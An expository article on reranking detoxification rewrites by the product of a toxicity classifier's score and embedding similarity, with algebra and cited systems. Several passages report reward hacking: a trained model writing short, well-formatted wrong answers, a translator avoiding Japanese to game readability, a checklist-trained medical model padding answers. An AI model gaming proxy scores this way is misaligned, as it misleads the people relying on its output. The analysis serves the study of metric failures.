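# Choosing generated text by a toxicity classifier and an embedding similarity score, and how that choice goes wrong

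## The selection rule and the systems that use it

Text detoxification means rewriting a toxic sentence to remove insults or profanity while keeping its message. It is a form of text style transfer, in which a program changes one property of a text, such as its formality or politeness, without changing the content. The main intended use is moderation, and *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (Alimova, Monogov et al., 2026) presents detoxification as an alternative to deleting abusive posts. In a typical English example, "getting my ass kicked by gre practice tests" becomes "getting kicked by gre practice tests".

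That pair comes from TextDetox, a competition that ran for nine languages in 2024 and fifteen in 2025. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) limits the task to vulgar or profane wording and excludes hateful attacks on people or groups. Even so, some sentences have no clean equivalent. The Japanese annotator considered 3,488 sentences and rewrote 600; most of the others were toxic throughout, so removing the toxicity would have left nothing to preserve (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*).

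### The generator and the two scores

The rewrites usually come from a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to estimate which word or word fragment comes next. It builds a sentence one fragment at a time and can pick each fragment at random according to those estimates, so two runs on the same toxic sentence tend to give different rewrites. A setting called the temperature controls how often the model picks less likely fragments. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, sample at several temperatures because a low one can leave harmful wording in place, while a high one can damage fluency or lose the meaning. Beam search, a less random method, extends several partial sentences at once and keeps the most probable. With any of these methods, the finished rewrites of the same input are called candidates, and the system keeps one of them.

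A second model, the toxicity classifier, scores the candidates. It is trained on texts that people have labelled toxic or neutral, and it outputs a number between 0 and 1 that is treated as the probability that a text is toxic. For the 2024 competition, Dementieva and colleagues further trained XLM-R, a multilingual language model, on 5,000 labelled texts per language, half of them toxic. The non-toxicity score, called STA (short for "style transfer accuracy"), is one minus the classifier's output. The classifier is given only the candidate, not the source, so a pleasant remark about the weather can score as well as a faithful rewrite.

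Catching the remark about the weather takes a comparison with the source, and this is the job of a sentence embedding. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a sentence, and training pushes sentences with similar meanings towards similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The similarity score, or SIM, is the cosine of the angle between the source's arrow and the candidate's:

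SIM(x, y) = e(x) · e(y) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(y)‖)

Here x is the source, y is the candidate, and e(x) and e(y) are their embeddings. The dot means multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the results, and the double bars mean the length of an embedding treated as an arrow. A verbatim copy scores 1. The cosine can fall to −1, but negative values were very rare between paraphrases in the experiments in *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization* (2024), and its method replaces them with 0.

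People want a rewrite that a careful reader would find inoffensive and faithful to the original. That is the rewrite's true quality, which STA and SIM don't measure directly. They are proxy scores, meaning computable numbers used in its place.

### The rule

Write C(x) for the set of candidates that the generator produced from the source x. The selection rule is then:

choose the y in C(x) that maximises STA(y) × SIM(x, y), where STA(y) = 1 − P(toxic | y)

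Reranking means scoring finished candidates and keeping the best, without changing the model that generated them. It is called best-of-n when all n candidates come from one model. The selection rule maximises the product score.

A small example, with invented numbers, shows the rule at work. The source is "That was a damn stupid decision and everyone knows it."

| Candidate | P(toxic) | STA | SIM | STA × SIM | P(toxic) × SIM |
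|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source, copied unchanged | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| "I can't help with that request." | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| "That was a poor decision and everyone knows it." | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

The product score selects the real rewrite. The last column shows the mistake of multiplying similarity by the toxicity probability without first subtracting that probability from 1. The rule then selects the unchanged insult, because no other candidate is both so toxic and so close to the source.

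The slip is easy to make from the published descriptions. Rykov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2024), in *SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, write that they chose outputs by "a product of similarity and toxicity scores". Read literally, that is the last column. Their system came first on the competition's automatic leaderboard, which would hardly have happened had it picked the most toxic candidates, so they must have multiplied by the non-toxic probability. Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025), in *SynthDetoxM*, define STA as one minus the probability of toxicity, but elsewhere in the same paper they call it a toxicity score, in explaining a different formula that ranks example pairs for a prompt:

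Score = 1 − [(1 − STA(x)) / (1 − STA(y))] × (1 − SIM(x, y))

Suppose a source has toxicity 0.9 and two rewrites each have similarity 0.8. If STA means non-toxicity, a rewrite with toxicity 0.1 scores −0.8 and one as toxic as the source scores 0.8, so the rule prefers the wrong one. If STA means toxicity, the cleaner rewrite scores about 0.98 and the toxic one 0.8, as intended. SIM is also called a "cosine distance", although a copy has a SIM of 1 and its distance would be 0. Anyone who reimplements these systems should check the direction of both scores on a copied input before trusting the output.

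### Why multiply

Moskovskiy and colleagues give a practical reason for multiplying the scores. Language models often fail at detoxification by refusing because the input is toxic, or by returning the input unchanged. A refusal scores low on similarity because it has little to do with the source, while a copy scores low on STA because it keeps the toxicity. When the scores are multiplied, one low score is enough to lower the overall score.

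The argument for combining scores sentence by sentence predates detoxification by language model and first concerned the evaluation of whole systems. In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) objected to averaging each measure over the test set before combining the averages. To show the problem, they built a program that did no style transfer. It copied its input some of the time and otherwise returned a random sentence in the target style. On a formality dataset, this program scored 58.9 by the geometric mean of the averages, ahead of two published systems at 58.7 and 58.5, because the copies raised its average similarity and the random sentences raised its average style accuracy. When Krishna and colleagues instead multiplied accuracy, similarity and fluency for each sentence before averaging, the program scored 7.3 and the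 two published systems scored 20.0 and 18.6.

TextDetox adopted that measure as its joint score, J, which is the average of STA × SIM × a fluency term over the test items. The selection rule uses the same product without the fluency term. In the competition, that term compares an output with a human rewrite. A system rewriting a new sentence has no human rewrite, so it can compute only STA and SIM.

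### Earlier rerankers

Detoxification systems were choosing among alternatives before anyone applied the product to whole sentences. *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (Dale, Voronov and colleagues, 2021) presented two such systems. CondBERT finds the toxic words in a sentence, uses the language model BERT to propose substitutes for each, penalises toxic substitutes and ranks the rest by how close their embeddings are to that of the original word. ParaGeDi rewrites the whole sentence, producing ten paraphrases by beam search and keeping the one that a classifier scores as least toxic. Dale and colleagues trained two classifiers on separate halves of their data, one for choosing and one for evaluation, a precaution that matters a good deal in the later history of the rule. In their tests, removing the reranking from ParaGeDi did not affect performance, and neither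 did removing the similarity control from CondBERT.

The product arrived as a selection rule with Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and Jurafsky (2022), in *Prompt-and-Rerank*, a method for style transfer in general. They sample several outputs from a language model, leave the model unchanged, and justify multiplication by Bayes' rule. The probability that y is the right output, given source x and target style s, is proportional to

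p(x | y) × p(s | y) × p(y)

They identify the three factors with similarity, strength of style and fluency. The algebra is sound for probabilities, but some of the numbers they put in are not probabilities. For p(x | y) they substitute BERTScore, a similarity measure computed from embeddings. The derivation therefore motivates the product but does not prove that it ranks candidates correctly. They also tried leaving out the fluency factor because it penalised long sentences and rare words. The remaining product has the same two-part form as the detoxification rule.

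Other rerankers combine the two scores differently or leave similarity out. *XDetox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds up how much each word contributes to a toxicity prediction and keeps the candidate with the smallest total, without considering similarity. Shao and colleagues use a weighted sum, λ × STA + (1 − λ) × SIM. The weight λ, a number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance, determines how far a high value on one score can make up for a low value on the other.

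### Four systems

Four recent systems apply the non-toxicity and similarity scores to whole sentences. Three of them, SynthDetoxM, SmurfCat and Tatoxa, appear above. *MetaDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Bourbour Hosseinbeigi, Saeidi Kelishami et al., 2025) describes the fourth. All four measure similarity with LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model, and toxicity mainly with XLM-R-type classifiers. They differ in what they choose between and in how precisely the formula is stated.

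| System | Candidates per sentence | Purpose of the choice | Stated combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthDetoxM (Moskovskiy and colleagues) | Rewrites by several different models | Building training data | STA and SIM "multiplied" |
| SmurfCat (Rykov and colleagues) | 10 generated, 5 kept for scoring | Final output | "Product" |
| MetaDetox (Bourbour Hosseinbeigi and colleagues) | 15, in three style groups of five | Final output | Two criteria, no formula, within a group; STA × SIM × fluency between styles |
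| Tatoxa (Alimova and colleagues) | 180 | Final output | "Highest combined score" |

A model needs pairs of toxic and clean sentences to learn detoxification, but few languages have many. SynthDetoxM addresses this shortage. Moskovskiy and colleagues gathered toxic comments in German, French, Spanish and Russian, then prompted open language models with a few worked examples to rewrite the comments. They name nine models but elsewhere mention five sets of rewrites per language. After removing refusals and rewrites that barely reduced toxicity, they ranked the rest by the product and kept the top scorers, which gave 16,000 pairs. They selected Qwen 2.5's rewrites most often. When they read its output, they noticed that it sometimes inserted Chinese into text in other languages, a fault the product has no separate term for.

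SmurfCat selects its output at inference time. Rykov and colleagues trained mT0-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters, to detoxify text, and then generated ten candidates with diverse beam search. This method divides the partial sentences into groups and penalises the groups for resembling one another, so that the reranker has different candidates to choose from. They then scored the five most likely of the ten.

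MetaDetox involves no training. Bourbour Hosseinbeigi and colleagues prompted DeepSeek, a large language model, to find the toxic words, explain them and write mild, neutral and formal versions. They generated five candidates in each style, although one sentence of the paper gives the number as two, and reranked each group by similarity and toxicity. They do not state how they weighed the two criteria. They then submitted all three versions of every sentence to the competition's own evaluation system and, for each sentence, kept the version with the highest J. This last step goes further than in the other systems, because J is the leaderboard measure and includes a fluency term that a system cannot normally compute.

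Tatoxa, for the Tatar language, has by far the largest pool of candidates. Alimova and colleagues trained three adapters (small sets of added weights) on different parts of their data, attached each to the same mT0-XL model and drew 60 candidates from each. A single attempt can leave some toxicity in place or remove so much that the meaning changes, and they reason that a large pool should contain something in between. They rank the candidates by neutrality and similarity and take the one with the "highest combined score". The paper doesn't specify whether this score is a product, a sum or something else, but a product is most likely because their evaluation uses the product J.

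### Reranking, filtering and training on the score

A system can use the same two scores to filter texts or to rerank them, and the risks differ. A threshold filter checks each text on its own against a fixed threshold. It can reject every text, and it treats one that barely passes the same as one that passes easily. A reranker always returns a candidate, even for a sentence with no acceptable rewrite, and it ranks a score of 0.93 above one of 0.92 even when the difference means little.

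Dementieva and colleagues report that one team in the 2024 competition used reinforcement learning with the toxicity classifier as the source of reward. This training shifts the generator's weights towards text that the classifier scores well, which affects every later output. Reranking leaves the weights unchanged, so it can only choose from text the generator would have written anyway.

SmurfCat uses automatic scores to filter training data, to train the model and to rerank its outputs. Rykov and colleagues first filtered machine-translated training pairs, requiring a toxicity of at least 0.9 for the toxic sentence, at most 0.1 for the neutral one, and a similarity of at least 0.8. In Amharic, 1,323 of 19,700 pairs passed. Later they generated candidates for the competition's test sentences, marked the highest-scoring one in each set as preferred and the others as rejected, and trained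 the model further on those preferences with ORPO. They then reranked the new model's outputs by the same score. In SynthDetoxM, the effect on training is less obvious. Its reranking doesn't change any generator, but a model later trained on the chosen pairs learns from outputs selected by the product of the scores.

The selection rule can choose a bad output even when nobody is trying to game the metric, because it takes whichever candidate scores highest. Suppose the generator produces 180 candidates, and one of them happens to keep the insult but misspell it in a way the classifier misses. Its STA is close to 1, and its SIM is high because hardly anything else has changed, so it gets the highest score and the reranker selects it. People also sometimes tune a system to a leaderboard on purpose, and Dementieva and colleagues suspected some teams of this in 2024.

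## What multiplying the two scores rewards

How heavily the product penalises a low score, and which candidate wins when several do well on both, follow from some short algebra.

### Ratios, not differences

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition and never changes which of two positive numbers is larger. Ranking candidates by the product score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by a sum:

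log(STA × SIM) = log STA + log SIM

Equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal ratios, so candidate A beats candidate B exactly when

STA(A) / STA(B) > SIM(B) / SIM(A)

Multiplying the scores makes one very low score hard to make up for. Raising STA from 0.10 to 0.20 doubles the product, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 increases the product by only 12.5 percent. A candidate with half its rival's similarity needs twice its rival's STA to tie, which is impossible if the rival's STA is above 0.5. A product of scores between 0 and 1 can never exceed the lowest of them, and *FACES* (2026) uses this property as a design principle for training emotional-support chatbots.

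The effect of a small gain in one score also depends on the other score. The derivative of STA × SIM with respect to SIM is STA, so a little extra similarity adds almost nothing to the product for a candidate with an STA of 0.05, and almost its full amount for one with an STA of 0.97. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property to train language models to ramble less. It multiplies the reward for a good answer by a score for brevity, so brevity adds little unless the answer is good.

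### Four candidates

Take the source "You're too damn stupid to understand this report." The candidates and scores below are invented.

| Candidate | Text | STA | SIM | STA × SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good rewrite | "You may have misunderstood this report." | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Light edit | "You're not bright enough to understand this report." | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that request." | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
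| Copy | The source, unchanged | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The refusal and the copy score far lower, as intended. The light edit scores highest, even though it still calls the reader stupid, because it contains no rude word for the classifier to detect and shares most of its wording with the source.

Rykov and colleagues print a few of this rule's choices from the preference data they used to train SmurfCat further. One source sentence expressed the hope that some people were "not dumb enough" to do something. Both printed candidates said "not naive enough", so the implied insult remained whichever one the rule chose. For another source, about a man called Nat, the rule preferred "Nate is just not good, ignore him", which gets his name wrong, to "Nat is just a bad person, ignore him". The paper doesn't give the two scores for these sentences, so it is unclear which score decided the choice.

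The example's product of 0.05 for the copy also assumes that the classifier scores the source as almost certainly toxic, and real scores are often less extreme. Moskovskiy and colleagues scored their toxic sources with Perspective, an online toxicity-scoring service, and the average STA ranged from 0.39 in German to 0.58 in French. A copy has a SIM of 1, so its product equals the STA of its source. Copying every French source would have earned an average product of 0.58, against 0.62 for the French rewrites they kept. The gap was much wider in German, at 0.39 against 0.68. Their separate filter against rewrites that barely reduced toxicity therefore matters, because the product penalizes a copy only as much as the classifier penalizes its source.

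### Which score settles the ranking

Multiplying the two scores ranks candidates in the same order as adding their logarithms, so the score whose logarithm varies more has more influence on the order. Which score varies more depends on the pool of candidates.

Suppose first that a pool contains everything from near-copies to clean rewrites, with STA between 0.05 and 0.99 and SIM between 0.80 and 0.92. The natural logarithm of STA then spans log(0.99/0.05), or about 2.99, while that of SIM spans only about 0.14, so STA almost entirely determines the ranking. A candidate with the best STA and the worst SIM scores 0.79, and one with the best SIM can beat it only if its STA is above 0.86.

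Suppose that every candidate in the pool passes the classifier, with STA between 0.97 and 0.99, while similarity varies as before. The logarithm of STA then varies by only 0.02, a seventh as much as the logarithm of SIM. A candidate with STA 0.97 and SIM 0.92 beats one with STA 0.99 and SIM 0.90, so a gain of 0.02 in similarity outweighs the full range of classifier scores. The ranking therefore depends on similarity, which is highest for the candidate that changed the least.

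A single pool can show both patterns. The classifier's scores separate the openly toxic candidates from the rest, and similarity then ranks the rest. If the generator is good at removing profanity, few of its candidates will be openly toxic, and the rule in effect picks the smallest edit that the classifier accepts. This is often sensible, since a detoxifier should preserve the message, but it goes wrong when the classifier should have rejected that edit.

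Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when several uncorrelated rewards are added, each reward's correlation with the total equals its standard deviation divided by the total's. This result fits the two patterns, and it applies to the product score because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the logarithms of the two scores are uncorrelated and their standard deviations are proportional to the ranges above, the correlation with the total in the mixed pool is about 0.999 for STA and about 0.05 for SIM. In the pool of clean candidates, it is 0.14 for STA and 0.99 for SIM.

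The effect can be drastic in training. Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. The readability score varied more. One model, based on Llama 3.2, avoided difficult Japanese words by writing no Japanese at all, and returned a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. A separate judge model rated its translations better than the untrained model's only 35.6 percent of the time. Rescaling the two rewards to have equal spread raised that to 68.8 percent. Two other base models improved even with the plain sum.

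Equalising the spread is riskier in a small pool. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a system for ranking lists of items that stretches each score to run from 0 to 1 within the group, replaces anything near 0 with a small positive floor, and then takes a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, a geometric mean ranks candidates just as the product does, so any change in the ranking comes from the stretching. If three candidates have scores (0.97, 0.92), (0.98, 0.86) and (0.99, 0.80), the plain product selects the first. After stretching, the first candidate's STA and the third's SIM both drop to the floor, so the second wins easily. The stretching has expanded a difference of 0.02 in STA, which may be noise, to almost the full range from 0 to 1.

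### When the product is a probability

Imagine a careful reader who makes two yes-or-no judgements about a candidate: whether it is inoffensive and whether it is faithful to the source. A good system would choose the candidate most likely to get a yes to both. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call this goal a logical AND and ask when separate scores are enough to compute it. With N for the first judgement and F for the second, the equation one would like to use is

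P(N and F | x, y) = P(N | x, y) × P(F | x, y)

It holds if the two judgements are independent once the source x and the candidate y are fixed. Without some such assumption, Wang and colleagues call the job "an impossible task", because each score describes one judgement and carries no information about how the two go together. With it, they arrive at the following quantity to maximise:

u(x, y) = Σ log σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ^ref(x))

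Here rᵢ is the raw score for property i from a reward model, a model trained to predict people's preferences. rᵢ^ref is the score of a reference response that counts as good enough, and σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. Summing log probabilities ranks candidates in the same order as multiplying the probabilities, so this formula is the detoxification rule with better-founded inputs.

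Independence can fail for the candidates that matter. Readers who notice the insult in the light edit will call it offensive but faithful, while those who miss it may find the edit inoffensive but feel that it has lost the original's hostility. Fewer readers then judge it both inoffensive and faithful than the product predicts. The error is small when both probabilities are high, because two events with probabilities a and b happen together with a probability of at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of the two. For the light edit, with 0.97 and 0.91, that range is 0.88 to 0.91. For a candidate with 0.60 on both, it is 0.20 to 0.60, so independence matters a great deal.

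A wrong probability does far more harm. If careful readers would accept the tone of the light edit only one time in five, the chance that they say yes to both questions can't exceed 0.20, however the two judgements are related. Yet the product of the scores is 0.88. It can be read as a probability only if both scores are calibrated. For STA, this means that readers would find about 97 percent of texts with a score of 0.97 inoffensive. Calibration describes averages, so a classifier can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about nearly every implied insult.

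STA can at least be read as an estimated probability. Toxicity classifiers learn from yes-or-no labels, and Wang and colleagues note that a model trained on such labels with the standard loss learns to estimate the probability of a yes. A cosine isn't learned from such labels, so a SIM of 0.84 doesn't mean that 84 percent of readers would call the candidate faithful. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that the cosines of learned embeddings can even be arbitrary when their dot products are unique. Parupudi (2026) writes in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* that this argument covers some linear models, which are much simpler than a sentence encoder.

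Parupudi's own experiments, on nineteen encoders that did not include LaBSE, gave more favorable results for cosine similarity as a way to rank sentence pairs. When an encoder spread its embeddings evenly, no other simple measure ranked the pairs better by a useful margin. When the embeddings crowded into a few directions, even unrelated sentences looked similar, and other measures ranked the pairs better.

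Two encoders can rank the candidates identically by similarity to the source and still lead the rule to different outputs, because the product depends on the SIM values as well as their order. Suppose one encoder gives the refusal a similarity of 0.25 and gives a faithful rewrite, whose STA is 0.70, a similarity of 0.84. The rule chooses the rewrite, whose product is 0.59 against the refusal's 0.25. If a second encoder squeezed all the cosines towards 1, so that every similarity s became 0.6 + 0.4s, the order would stay the same. But the refusal's similarity would rise to 0.70, and the rule would choose the refusal, with a product of 0.69 against the rewrite's 0.66.

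*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) proposes a toxicity score that depends less on calibration. It compares the candidate's non-toxicity with that of the source and of a human rewrite. A candidate more toxic than the source gets 0, and one no more toxic than the human rewrite gets 1. Like the fluency term in J, this score is available only in evaluation. It would not have helped with the four candidates either. If the human rewrite had an STA of 0.93, the good rewrite, the light edit and the refusal would all score 1, and the light edit would win on similarity alone.

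### Other ways to combine the scores

Multiplying is one of several methods for ranking candidates by two scores. The table applies five of these methods to the same four candidates. The last two discard every candidate below 0.5 on one score and rank the rest by the other.

| Rule | Good rewrite | Light edit | Refusal | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
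| Minimum | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| STA at least 0.5, then highest SIM | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.25 | discarded |
| SIM at least 0.5, then highest STA | 0.93 | 0.97 | discarded | 0.05 |

The light edit beats the good rewrite on both scores, so it wins under any rule that treats a higher score as better. Changing the formula can only help when one candidate is better on one score and worse on the other. Getting the good rewrite to win requires different scores or extra information.

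The rules do differ on the crude failures. In the weighted sum that Shao and colleagues use, the copy wins if λ, the weight on STA, is below about 0.09, and the refusal wins if λ is above about 0.97. Between those values the sum looks as safe as the product, partly because the pool contains strong rewrites. If the only real rewrite scored 0.60 on both measures, its equal-weight average would be 0.60, and the refusal would beat it with 0.62. The rewrite would still beat the refusal under the product, by 0.36 to 0.25, and under the minimum, by 0.60 to 0.25.

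The minimum is the strictest about low scores, but it ignores the higher score. A candidate at (0.70, 0.70) ties with one at (0.70, 0.99), whereas the product ranks the second higher. However, errors in both scores affect the product. *FACES* calls multiplying every score overly sensitive to noise, and its reward averages three related scores about the user's state before multiplying by scores for strategy and response quality.

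Filtering on one score and ranking on the other makes explicit the two patterns from the previous pools, where one score determines which candidates are eligible and the other determines which of them wins. The product was originally close to this. Krishna and colleagues counted accuracy and fluency as either 0 or 1 for each sentence, so a sentence that failed on either scored zero and the others scored their similarity. Using the classifier's probability instead makes the penalty gradual, and Li and colleagues similarly describe multiplication by a continuous score as a soft gate. When they tried hard cut-offs in training, every one they tested gave lower task reward and overly short answers, which they attribute to the sudden jumps in reward. This finding only partly applies to reranking a finished list, which involves no such training, but a hard cut-off can still eliminate a candidate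 over a tiny difference in score.

There is also a good argument for hard gates. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that giving a difficult objective more weight in a sum often failed, because the model kept optimizing for the easier one. It worked better to give the easy reward only when the difficult one had passed a threshold. But a gate depends on the accuracy of its score. *Llama 2* (2023), on Meta's chat models, describes a training reward that used a safety score whenever that score fell below 0.15 or the prompt was marked as risky, and a helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 percent of the unsafe responses. On an unmarked prompt, an unsafe response that scored above the threshold would be rewarded for helpfulness alone.

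### Does requiring both work better in practice?

Wang and colleagues tested their version of AND on chatbot answers that should be both helpful and harmless. One experiment used plain best-of-n with up to 191 responses per prompt, which makes it unusually close to the detoxification rule. They counted a response as a win if a larger model, not used for selection, scored it above the base model's median on both properties. Responses chosen by the AND score won more often than those chosen by the best weighted sum they found, and had more balanced scores. Since best-of-n showed little reward hacking in their setting, they credit the gain mainly to the AND itself.

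Two features of the test favour that result. A response counted as a success only if it was good on every property, and the larger judge learned from the same preference data as the models that did the selecting, so it may share some of their errors. The losing method also differed from a weighted sum of STA and SIM because it added raw rewards, which have no upper limit. In the paper's example, one response has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. The two responses tie when their log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), are added. Multiplying the probabilities favours the balanced response by 0.81 to 0.45, but a simple average also favours it, by 0.90 to 0.72. Keeping scores between 0 and 1 therefore limits how much a high score can make up for a low one, even without multiplication.

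A generator trained on a sum of rewards can learn to exploit it. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the model had learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues kept the sum but adjusted its weights during training to favour whichever reward was lagging. A product would have given the wrong answers zero, but it ignores which of the two scores is higher. A candidate with STA 0.84 and SIM 0.93 gets the same product as the good rewrite, which has those scores swapped, even if readers would strongly prefer one of them.

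Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, identify two faults in a weighted sum. It gives too little weight to a dangerously low score and too much to improving a score that is already good enough. They doubled the penalty for harmlessness scores below a threshold and used a logarithm to shrink the gains above it. A judge model preferred the resulting answers on harmlessness in 75 percent of the comparisons that were not ties, and helpfulness was about level. Multiplying the scores handles the first fault well, but handles the second only for STA, where little room remains above 0.97. SIM reaches its maximum only for a verbatim copy, so the product keeps rewarding similarity well after a rewrite is faithful enough. Raising SIM from 0.84 to 0.91 increases the product by 8 percent, even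 if no reader would see any gain in meaning.

The clearest test of how much AND can help comes from medical advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model against checklists, with one point or more for each item its answer covered. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while a separate score based on doctors' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Grouping the same items, so that all the items in a group had to hold, recovered about a third of the loss. Even before training, grouping removed the reward for merely naming a relevant item, from 7.3 points under the sum to −0.3.

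The rest of the loss remained partly because an AND can apply only the conditions someone has written down. No checklist item forbade burying urgent advice under unrequested detail, so doing it carried no penalty until the researchers added explicit failure conditions. The detoxification product has only two conditions, so a candidate isn't penalized for an implied insult unless the insult lowers one of those two scores.

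## What a toxicity classifier's score measures

Whether an implied insult lowers the non-toxicity score depends on the classifier's training texts. The TextDetox classifier is a useful example because it computes the STA in the competition and in much of the work based on it.

### From labels to a score

Dementieva and colleagues trained XLM-R on labelled texts, most of them from existing collections. For each text, the model outputs one number for "neutral" and one for "toxic", and a standard formula converts the two into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the label the annotators chose.

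The usual training penalty is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the annotators' label. Suppose annotators marked 70 of 100 very similar texts as toxic. If the model gives each of them a toxicity of q, its average penalty is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.7. The score of a well-trained classifier therefore estimates how often annotators would call a text like this one toxic. It doesn't measure severity. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, point out that a text scoring 0.7 on Perspective need not be worse than one scoring 0.5. The classifier is only more certain about it.

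The annotators labelled different things. The sources listed by TextDetox (2024) include toxic comments in English, hate speech in Amharic, and hostile, hateful and offensive posts in Hindi, and the training data gives them all one "toxic" label. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) write in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* that toxicity classifiers in general learn an "idiosyncratic definition of toxicity" from their annotators.

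Training on half toxic and half neutral texts also affects what the probability means. If toxic and neutral texts look the same elsewhere but occur in different proportions, the correct odds are

odds of toxicity = score / (1 − score) × share toxic / share neutral

When half the texts in a collection are toxic, a score of 0.90 means the odds are 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. When only one in ten is toxic, the same score means even odds. Correcting for this keeps the candidates in the same order by STA but can shrink the gaps between them. In the second collection, STAs of 0.70 and 0.95 become 0.95 and 0.99, so similarity has more influence on the product of the two scores.

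Perspective has the same problem. Welbl and colleagues describe its scores as calibrated. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that its makers normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real collection of comments. Both can be true, because a score calibrated for one mixture of texts can be wrong for another.

### Rude words, offensive messages and harm

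People use "toxic" for rude words, for an offensive message and for harm to a reader. TextDetox counts a text as toxic for its rude words, even if its message is neutral. Perspective's public definition says a toxic comment is rude or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, however, the instructions to annotators allowed them to label a comment toxic for rudeness alone. It is also doubtful that toxic comments drive people away, because in an experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite (Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, 2025), people spent less time on social media when toxic posts were removed from their feeds.

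The three meanings give different results in some ordinary cases. The polite insult below comes from a research dataset, and the other examples are invented.

| Case | Rude words | Offensive message | Harm to a reader | Likely classifier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly profanity: "Damn, that was a good game." | Yes | No | Unlikely | False alarm |
| Polite insult: "The vast majority of [group] are poor because they don't value education." | No | Yes | Likely | Miss |
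| Quoted abuse: "He called me an idiot and nobody stepped in." | Yes | No | Depends on the reader | False alarm |
| Reclaimed term: someone proudly uses a former slur for their own group | Yes | Usually not | Depends on speaker and audience | False alarm |

Most of these classifiers score a text without information about its author, its target or the conversation around it, which explains the last column. Hartmann and colleagues quote a warning in the documentation of Detoxify, a widely used open classifier, that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". They also cite studies in which Perspective flagged reclaimed slurs too often and labelled replies that challenged hate speech as hateful.

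Better training would not settle all of these cases, because people disagree about them. For example, someone has to decide whether quoted abuse counts as toxic before anyone can say whether a classifier scored it wrongly. Welbl and colleagues found that their instructions to raters were ambiguous about quoted abuse, sarcasm and reclaimed slurs. Agreement among their raters was 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which they call fair and comparable to earlier work.

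### Polite insults and false alarms

The polite insult in the table comes from ToxiGen, a collection of 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, designed to express prejudice without slurs or profanity. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar, 2026) used ToxiGen to test DExperts, a method that steers a language model away from words that a second model, trained on toxic comments, rates as likely. Outputs counted as safe if their Perspective score was below 0.5. By that measure, 100 percent of outputs were safe with ordinary web prompts and 98.5 percent with ToxiGen prompts. Any polite insult that Perspective missed also counted as safe, so the small drop is weak evidence that DExperts works on implied hate.

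Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and they conclude that it systematically misses implicit hate speech, which often takes background knowledge to recognise. People also reword abuse on purpose to get past moderation. The review cites Gervais and colleagues (2025), who compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. At the best possible threshold, Perspective reached an F1 of 0.33 out of a maximum of 1. F1 is high only when a classifier finds most of the target texts and is mostly right about those it flags. Incivility is a broader idea than toxicity, so part of this failure comes from researchers using the tool to measure something it wasn't built for.

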